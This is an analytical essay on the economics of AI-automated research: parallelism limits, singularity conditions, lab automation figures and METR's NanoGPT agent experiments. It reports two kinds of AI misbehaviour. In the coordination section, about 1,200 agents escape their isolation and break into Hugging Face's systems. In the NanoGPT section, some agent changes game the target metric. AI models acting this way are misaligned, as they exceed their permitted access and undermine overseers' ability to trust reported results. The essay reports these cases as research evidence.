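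Some research work has to happen in order. A team can't tune a new network design until someone has chosen it, and often can't choose it until an earlier experiment has finished. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats Amdahl's law, from computer science, as a hard limit on what parallel work can achieve. Under this law, if one-sixth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than six times as fast as one worker could.

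The next table compares this limit with a constant λ of 0.6.

| Number of researchers | Speed if λ = 0.6 | Speed if one-sixth of the work is sequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 times | 16 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 6.0 |
| 1 million times | 4,000 | 6.0 |

The two rules agree for a tenfold expansion but differ by a factor of more than 600 for a millionfold one. Experience with ordinary-sized teams is therefore little evidence of what happens with millions of AI researchers.

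Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions Gustafson's law, which is based on the observation that people with more computing power tend to take on larger problems. A laboratory with more researchers could likewise run more projects at once, without finishing any of them sooner. That helps if the projects lead to separate improvements, but not if each project has to build on the results of the last.

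### How little is known about its size

Economists have estimated λ many times without agreeing on it. Sequeira and Neves (2020) reviewed these estimates statistically in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* because the results varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. In software, Erdil and colleagues' central estimates run from 0.39 for chess to above one. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

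An estimate of λ above one more likely reflects weak data than researchers speeding one another up, because records of steady growth determine only the ratio of λ to β.

The separate values of λ and β still affect forecasts. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 4.5 months. With their average values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, β is 0.43 and each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then takes about three years.

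### Unlimited speed from unlimited researchers

Trammell raised a problem in July 2026 that a precise estimate of λ would not solve. If λ is constant and above zero, Jones's equation allows any speed of progress, given enough researchers.

Trammell asks the reader to imagine a robot factory whose present engineers could double its productivity in a year. With λ = 0.6, the equation implies that about 74 million times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes. He considers this implausible for any number of today's engineers with today's tools. They would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds, before the factory produced robots any faster. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build it first.

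Chan and colleagues have a similar reservation. They note that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology". It covers whatever lets people or AI systems divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. The simulator is one example. Another is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can make use of more compute. The amount of research that counts is whichever of the two is scarcer:

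effective research effort = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can usefully divide its work among only 10,000, another million add nothing. Better tools raise this limit, but raising it is itself a research problem. Trammell thinks research inputs have usually been too scarce to reach the limit, so it would have left little trace in historical data.

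He distinguishes three cases for what happens after AI systems take over research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

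Suppose that parallelization technology is scarcer than AI labour and rises in proportion to A^θ (theta), while AI labour rises in proportion to A. In Jones's equation, growth then speeds up only if θ is above 1/r, because parallelization technology has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ = 0.6 and r = 1.2, θ must be above 0.83.

| θ | Time for the eleventh doubling, relative to the first |
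| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |

The first three rows match Trammell's three cases. In the last row, parallelization technology improves so slowly that growth fades even though r is above one.

An r above one is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Trammell says that if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, his model rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, as the standard one does. If they have improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology responds to research, which hardly anyone has studied.

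The timing of the limit also matters. Suppose that, just after automation, a laboratory's tools could support 32 times as many AI researchers as it can run. Even with θ at 0.5, research inputs would not reach the limit until efficiency had doubled ten times. With r = 1.2, progress would accelerate throughout those ten doublings and slow only afterwards.

### Whether AI systems can share work better than people

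Even with a vast number of chips, a laboratory could not run every possible AI experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell gives the example of a model with ten trillion parameters, each of which can take only two values. Just storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

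Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with the same weights (the numbers that training produces) and can start with the same context, so it doesn't need years of education. Copies can also exchange code and experiment records directly. He expects the switch from people to machines to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but a workforce that grows fast enough could still reach the new limit.

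Some evidence suggests that large groups of agents can coordinate. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, organised themselves over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't show how much more those agents achieved than a hundred would have, which is what λ measures.

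Copies that share weights tend to think alike. Trammell thinks today's systems have much less diversity of thought than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects developers to be able to train copies to think differently, eventually producing teams more varied than human ones.

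Some benefits of automation don't depend on how many AI researchers there are. Each one can become more intelligent, or develop better research taste, much faster than a person can. Trammell adds that AI systems presumably won't leave to found a competitor, and that some economic models imply this would help progress a great deal.

A laboratory could also use its compute to make each copy think faster instead of running more copies. Jones's equation treats doubling the number of researchers and doubling their thinking speed as equivalent, but only doubling their speed halves the time needed for a chain of reasoning whose steps must happen in order. Faster thinking should therefore suffer less from duplication and coordination than the usual estimates of λ imply, although it doesn't shorten experiments.

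### An experiment with growing numbers of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or add to the work of coordinating the group. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see whether that size increased.

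The limits of parallel work are hard to separate from the growing difficulty of the problem. If 1,000 agents make only twice as much progress in a day as 100 do, they may be getting in one another's way, or they may have used up the easy improvements early in the day. One solution is to measure how long each group takes to reach the same training speed, so that every group has the same amount of progress to make. If ten times as many agents need a quarter of the time, λ, the exponent on labour, is about 0.6. If the next tenfold increase barely shortens the time, λ isn't constant and the group has reached a limit.

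The experimenters would also have to give each agent its own compute for tests, or the result would partly reflect a shortage of chips. Even then, it would apply mainly to small models, which train quickly, and less to research in which an agent waits months for a test to finish.

### A test for a finite-time singularity

In August 2026, Ord examined how long the feedback loop takes, whereas Trammell's limit concerns how much research can go on at once. Ord first asked what conditions a growth equation must meet to reach infinity at a definite date.

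Suppose that A grows at a rate f(A), which depends only on A itself. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the total time to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, the equation has a finite-time singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the total is finite exactly when λ exceeds β, so every lasting acceleration ends in a singularity.

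In others, including Ord's main example, dA/dt = A log(A), the times have no finite sum. The table shows how many years A takes to reach various levels under three equations, starting from 10.

| Growth per year | To 100 | To 10,000 | To 100 million | To infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.3 | 6.9 | 16.1 | never |
| A log(A) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | never |
| A^1.5 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

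The first row is ordinary exponential growth. In the second row, the logarithm of A doubles about every eight months, so A eventually overtakes any exponential but remains finite on any given date.

Ord suggests how such an equation might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers and each learns a little from the others, each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that it applies only in a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity. A small amount of duplicated work, or slightly harder ideas, could push growth out of that range.

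The example also shows that a forecast from local measurements can fail badly. At A = 10, the second equation behaves like a power law, and 1 per cent more A makes A grow about 1.43 per cent faster. Someone who measured this relationship and assumed it would stay constant would predict a singularity in exactly one year, but A would reach only about 520 by then. Ord concludes that measuring the feedback over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless researchers already know the form of the equation.

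### The time around the loop

All these equations treat progress as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a better system before that system can contribute to research. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations and epidemics.

A singularity is impossible if rounds have a fixed length, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each one adds a finite amount. Suppose each round takes a month and multiplies efficiency by the square of the previous round's factor, giving gains of 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time falls from a month to about four days by the fourth round, but efficiency is still finite on every date.

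A singularity therefore requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that their lengths add up to a finite time. The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount. Ord proves that these two conditions are necessary and together sufficient. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The next table compares this with a case in which no round can take less than one month.

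| End of round | Each round takes half as long | The same, but never under one month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 11.25 months | 11.5 months |
| 10 | 11.99 months | 17.5 months |
| 20 | just under 12 months | 27.5 months |
| All rounds | 12 months | no limit |

In the middle column, infinitely many rounds finish within twelve months, so A reaches a singularity even if each round adds only a fixed amount to it. However, the twentieth round would need to take only half a minute. In the right-hand column, 16 rounds finish in the first two years. If each round multiplies A by ten, A rises by a factor of 10^16 in that time, but it stays finite at every later date, however large the gains are.

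The rounds can also keep getting shorter for ever without producing a singularity. If the first round takes six months, the second three, the third two, and the nth 6/n, then the first hundred rounds take about 31 months and the first thousand about 45, and the total grows without limit.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a related conclusion with a different model. It expresses its stability threshold as a reproduction number for small gains in research capability, and growth runs away if the number is above one. If the number is 1.2 and a round takes six months, the effect of such a gain can grow by at most 20 per cent per round, even with unlimited research speed. At that rate, the effect would take almost two years to double. Only stronger feedback or shorter rounds would speed it up.

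### Which steps set the shortest round

The time each round takes depends on the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way to train models, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting the software around it will probably run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improves.

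The longest step in developing a new model seems to be the main training run, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such steps would slow an intelligence explosion. They write that developers can reduce the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level of capability sooner.

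A laboratory that uses a gain in training efficiency to shorten a run can't use the same gain to train a stronger model. Suppose training efficiency doubles ten times. The laboratory could shorten a three-month run to about two hours, but the resulting model would be no better than before. If it used half the doublings to shorten the run and the other half to train a stronger model, the run would take about three days and use 32 times as much effective compute as the original.

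Making the same model cheaper to run avoids this trade-off because it adds AI researchers without a new training run. An explosion in the amount of AI labour could therefore have much shorter rounds than one that depends on more capable models, at least until those savings run out.

Some delay would remain in either case, because a training run is a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. Many experiments have the same structure. Trammell notes that more chips let a laboratory run more of these sequences at once, but shortening each one requires something like faster chips. With a fixed stock of chips, any time savings would have to come from algorithms that need fewer steps.

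Nobody outside the laboratories knows how long their rounds take. Ord suggests governments might require companies to report these times, especially for the main training run and for later training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. If the times stopped falling, that would be evidence against a coming singularity, even if capabilities were still rising quickly.

### Fast progress without a singularity

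Ord expects a minimum round length to change the shape of an intelligence explosion. As AI systems take over more of the research, rounds become shorter and the growth rate rises. Once rounds can't get any shorter, if each one brings the same percentage gain, A grows exponentially but much faster than it did under human researchers. Eventually A approaches an upper limit and growth slows.

The exponential phase could be extremely fast. If rounds took one month and each one doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold in a year. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency now doubles every six months, and at that pace the same progress would take six years. Ord also considers a case in which AI speeds up progress tenfold but leaves the growth curve otherwise unchanged. Society would then have one year to adapt to advances that would have taken a decade.

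## What AI labour adds to AI research today

The models discussed so far describe what would happen if AI systems did most or all of the research. Laboratories now use enough AI labour for researchers to check part of this against data. Three quantities are easy to confuse: how much of the work AI does, how much more human researchers achieve with it, and how fast AI systems improve. A laboratory could have AI do all its programming and still progress no faster if programming had not been limiting its progress.

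### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's measurements of its own work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because the records miss some of Claude's code and the code not attributed to Claude includes lines that nobody typed by hand. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

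In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

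Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Even if every rating is right, AI that leads a quarter of the work may produce less than a quarter of the progress, since the remaining tasks may matter more.

OpenAI has published less. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues quote. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in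 more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

### How much more researchers achieve

Studies usually measure how much AI raises researchers' productivity by surveying them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the self-reported gain was 1.4-fold to twofold.

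People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown no longer applies, but developers may still misjudge how much the tools help them.

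Counting code avoids relying on people to judge their own productivity, but it measures activity rather than output. Anthropic says its own eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. According to MIT Sloan's account of Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

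Some of the gain is lost at steps that AI hasn't sped up. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Some of the extra work is also worth less than it appears. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it would be wrong to count it as four years of research.

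Anthropic has also tested parts of the research process directly, with impressive results that need some unpacking:

- Claude Mythos Preview made the code for training a small model run about 52 times as fast, compared with about three times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.
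- On an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, however, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
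- The decisions on which Mythos Preview beat researchers 64 per cent of the time were 129 that Anthropic had picked because the researcher took a detour. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

Given the last result, the 64 per cent figure suggests that Claude would be useful for catching mistakes, but not that it chooses better than researchers in general.

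### Whether models are improving faster

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress. This is compatible with a fourfold gain in researchers' output, though it isn't evidence for one. Suppose the gain is real and works like a fourfold increase in labour. If labour's weight in research effort is a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget, effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With λ = 0.6, progress then becomes only about 1.3 times as fast.

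Other measures do show an acceleration. Anthropic points out that the length of task models can complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. But Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* dates the acceleration to after 2024, and Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025, so something else, such as more compute or new training methods, must have caused at least the beginning of it.

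Todd would watch Anthropic's own capability index rather than Epoch AI's, because coding and agent skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. Time horizons are becoming harder to use, since METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

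Progress in models also lags behind the research that produces it. Researchers can measure a gain only after a laboratory has trained a model that includes it, so even a large effect from the agents working in August 2026 might not show up for months.

### AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

Surveys and code counts are hard to interpret, so METR (2026) looked for a research problem where it could put a price on the work of both people and AI agents. It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, but some of the ideas have spread, including Muon, an optimiser invented for the contest that is now widely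 used.

To estimate what the improvements cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent speed-up. METR also asked a language model to judge the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. Those estimates were too low for the six records, so METR scaled them all up to match the contributors' answers. The result is about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This excludes background work on ideas, which one contributor estimated took him about 500 hours over the year.

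The cost of each 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation this corresponds to a β close to zero, which would strongly favour acceleration. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range. One reason for doubt is that the cost rose about twelvefold earlier in the contest. The first improvements cost only about $200 per 1 per cent, when contributors were mostly copying or adapting known techniques, but later ones required them to invent more of their own.

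METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. The budget covered running the model and its experiments. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

| | Speed-up for up to $10,000 | Expenditure horizon |
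| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |
| People, at METR's estimated cost | 4% | |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the programs. The remaining two models had small positive horizons, and the lowest of the six above zero was $600.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer which of the changes by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 he would accept. He would have kept about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's, leaving each with a speed-up of less than 1 per cent. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of how the program loads its data, which the model found by timing each step. He described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some exploited the exact target, for example by stopping the run at the first check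 that met it.

The horizons depend on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If a 1 per cent improvement costs people $1,000, the horizons of the two best models drop to between $120 and $160. If it costs $10,000, they rise to between $9,400 and $14,400. Agents spent 70 to 90 per cent of their budgets on experiments. METR thinks a better set-up would cut this, but doesn't expect the savings to raise the maximum speed-up much.

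The two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". This suggests that a shortage of compute had little to do with the agents' small gains. It doesn't settle whether experiments limit research on large models, because a shortage is least likely with a model that trains in under two minutes.

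Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small model 52-fold in Anthropic's test, while another Claude model managed only 1.5 per cent on NanoGPT. The models differ, but the main reason for the gap is surely the starting point. Anthropic's code had plenty of obvious faults to fix, whereas people had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours on NanoGPT. Laboratories have also worked hard on their own training code, so NanoGPT is the better guide to what agents could add there.

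### The apple-picking model

METR interprets these results with the apple-picking model, which Cunningham and Manish Shetty proposed in April 2026. The model compares improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach any apple with enough effort, while agents can reach only the low ones, meaning certain types of improvement, but pick them with very little effort.

Suppose an agent can find only three improvements of 1 per cent, at $100 each, and people need $2,500 to find each one. The first $300 spent on the agent buys what would cost $7,500 in human labour, but the next $10,000 buys nothing. A laboratory therefore can't double its gain by running a successful agent twice, because the first run has already found every improvement the agent can find.

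The model also predicts that earlier human work on a problem leaves the agent's relative performance unchanged, while earlier work by agents reduces it, because people find improvements at every level of difficulty and agents use up the easier ones. In an earlier note, METR (2026) counted four recent NanoGPT records that the contest credits to AI agents. At least one of them came before record 78, which made the test somewhat harder than if only people had worked on the program.

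On this view, each new agent brings a saving but not a lasting acceleration. In the example, the laboratory saves $7,200, and then people carry on at the old cost. Progress keeps speeding up only if each new model can reach enough additional apples. This is similar to Tadepalli's condition that the share of tasks needing people must keep shrinking.

Newer models may do considerably better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest limited to the optimiser. The starting score was 3,290 and the best human score was 2,600 (lower is better). Each model's best run closed the following share of that gap.

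| Model | After 24 hours | Final result | Length of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5 doubled its first day's gain over the following week, which looks unlike an agent that quickly runs out of improvements to find. But all the models were behind the human record. Matching published results is easier than beating them, and a model may remember the solutions. METR discarded a set of its own runs that started from an older record because the models knew later improvements, and one had written that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". The results are good evidence that newer models are better at this kind of work, but weak evidence about how much they would add to the best existing program.

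### Growth spurts and narrow capabilities

Agents improve fastest on problems where they can repeatedly try something and measure the result. Checking a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, while testing a new architecture for a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run or getting more out of a finished model than with designing new architectures.

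When AI helps with some parts of research more than others, it can produce a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. This can happen when two processes are both necessary. Suppose training a model requires 50 hours of chip time for each process, and AI can speed up only the second. Making the second process twice as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 75. Making it ten times as fast cuts the total to 55, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. A 1 per cent gain in the second process saves about half an hour at first, but only about three minutes once that process takes five hours.

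A low limit on possible improvement can have the same effect. If a program already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so it would help to know which kinds of algorithms AI is now helping laboratories improve.

Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency can rise ever faster while each increase adds less and less to the broad capabilities that the wider economy uses. The narrow area might still include much of mathematics and programming, since results there are also easy to check. The acceleration could also spread, because a system optimising only for a benchmark score could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data, which would help almost everywhere.

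Nathan Lambert argued in 2025 that much of AI research is too messy for this kind of optimisation. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes how his team added a small dataset to teach a model to follow instructions and found that it also got better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, not a hill that one can climb. Agents have since become much more capable, but the example still shows the difficulty, because nobody had set a target that would have led an optimiser to try that dataset for mathematics. An agent could have found the effect by testing many datasets against many skills, but that would have taken far more experiments.

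### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun. They estimate that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient lets a laboratory train a model that scores about 0.065 ECI points higher. They also set r to 1, which means that 1 per cent more research effort eventually supports 1 per cent more efficiency. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 points adds at least 1 per cent to research effort, or about 15 per cent for a full point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

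Nobody has measured how much research effort an ECI point adds, so it has been estimated from productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point added about 9 per cent (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). This is below the threshold of 15 per cent a point, which would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

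Even 9 per cent is probably too high, as the authors acknowledge, because staff may overestimate their gains and labour is only one part of research effort. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller gains and a weight of one third for labour.

| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Extra effort per point if labour is the only input | If labour's weight is a third |
| --- | --- | --- |
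| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2-fold | 4% | 1.5% |
| 4-fold | 9% | 2.9% |
| **Needed for acceleration** | **15%** | **15%** |

The first two rows use the range from METR's survey, though its respondents weren't all AI researchers and may have used other models.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency and research effort both growing threefold a year, which gives an r of 1. The efficiency figure covers only pretraining and dates from 2024. With Epoch AI's guess of tenfold for all kinds of progress, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold rise in compute for coding models means that research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. If running AI researchers made up 5 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year,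 the threshold would rise to about 18 per cent. The calculation leaves this out because nobody outside the laboratories knows the share.

The 0.065-point figure is based on better data, the relation between training compute and ECI scores across many models. But it depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does, and the evidence on scale gives reason to doubt that.

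I think the biggest weakness is that 9 per cent is an average over more than a year of rapid change. If productivity rose to only 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and to four times its starting level over the last six, the average would be the same, but each of the last six points would have added about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough but could become so soon. In a note on the paper for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

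### What laboratories could publish

Most of the missing numbers exist inside a few companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would most like to see:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, from which outsiders could calculate how fast algorithms are improving
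- research spending over time, divided between staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers
- the share of technical advances that AI systems produced
- results on real training problems for people alone, agents alone and people working with agents, at several budgets.

The last item would fill a large gap in METR's NanoGPT study, which tested only agents working alone. Most researchers work with AI, and a person who picks the promising ideas and leaves the tuning to an agent might achieve more than either could alone, though METR's 2025 trial shows that this isn't guaranteed.

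To measure how much each gain in capability adds to research, the paper proposes a randomised trial in which some researchers get a more capable model than others. A laboratory could run a simple version by giving half its teams a new model a month early, provided it measured finished improvements rather than lines of code. The paper also suggests a version of Ho and Whitfill's trial that varies labour as well as compute, with AI agents replacing some of the people to reduce the cost.

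Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expected a large gain from more researchers alone, compute would be less of a bottleneck than the pessimistic estimates imply. The answers would be guesses and cover only a doubling, but managers make similar judgements whenever they divide a budget between hiring and chips.

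## How fast and how far the combined models run

A self-sustaining feedback loop might still produce only a short burst of progress, or an acceleration too gentle to notice for years. To predict how fast and how far it would run, forecasters have to combine r with the loop's initial speed, the shortage of compute and the limits of software.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

The usual starting point is Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework of 2023, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises. Davidson first uses a comparison with the human brain, which Ajeya Cotra developed in 2020, to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything. He then divides software and hardware research into many tasks and forecasts how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating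 20 per cent of them to automating all of them. Each newly automated task adds research effort, which raises efficiency and makes the next tasks easier to automate. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the model with newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, predicts 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that these models describe the period after full automation well.

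### The speed-up when AI takes over

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought covers that later period. It starts when 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at a company, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while compute stays the same.

The first input is how much faster software then improves. Davidson and Houlden collected estimates from several sources, including AI 2027, an April 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others.

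| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
| --- | --- |
| Ask five researchers for the total effect | 10 times |
| Ask the same five about each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
| Ask researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them | 21 times |
| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that matches the best human coders | 5 times |
| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that also matches the best researchers | 417 times |
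| A formula with λ = 0.6 and a labour weight of 0.5 | 15 times |

The formula applies λ to the number of researchers but not to their thinking speed. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, lower than all but one of these figures, because they expect earlier AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements. Eight is still high if labour can't easily replace experiments. For example, when σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, unlimited labour only doubles research effort.

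### How far software can improve

Nobody has measured how far software is from its limit on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations. If training the first system that can automate AI research takes 10^28, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

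They then list ways in which human learning itself falls short of the limit.

| Shortcoming of human learning | Possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Little of what a researcher learns concerns AI research | 3 to 10 times |
| Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300 times |
| A brain has to satisfy physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
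| No one person has all the genes that favour intelligence | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution did not find the best learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| People can coordinate only through language | 3 to 10 times |

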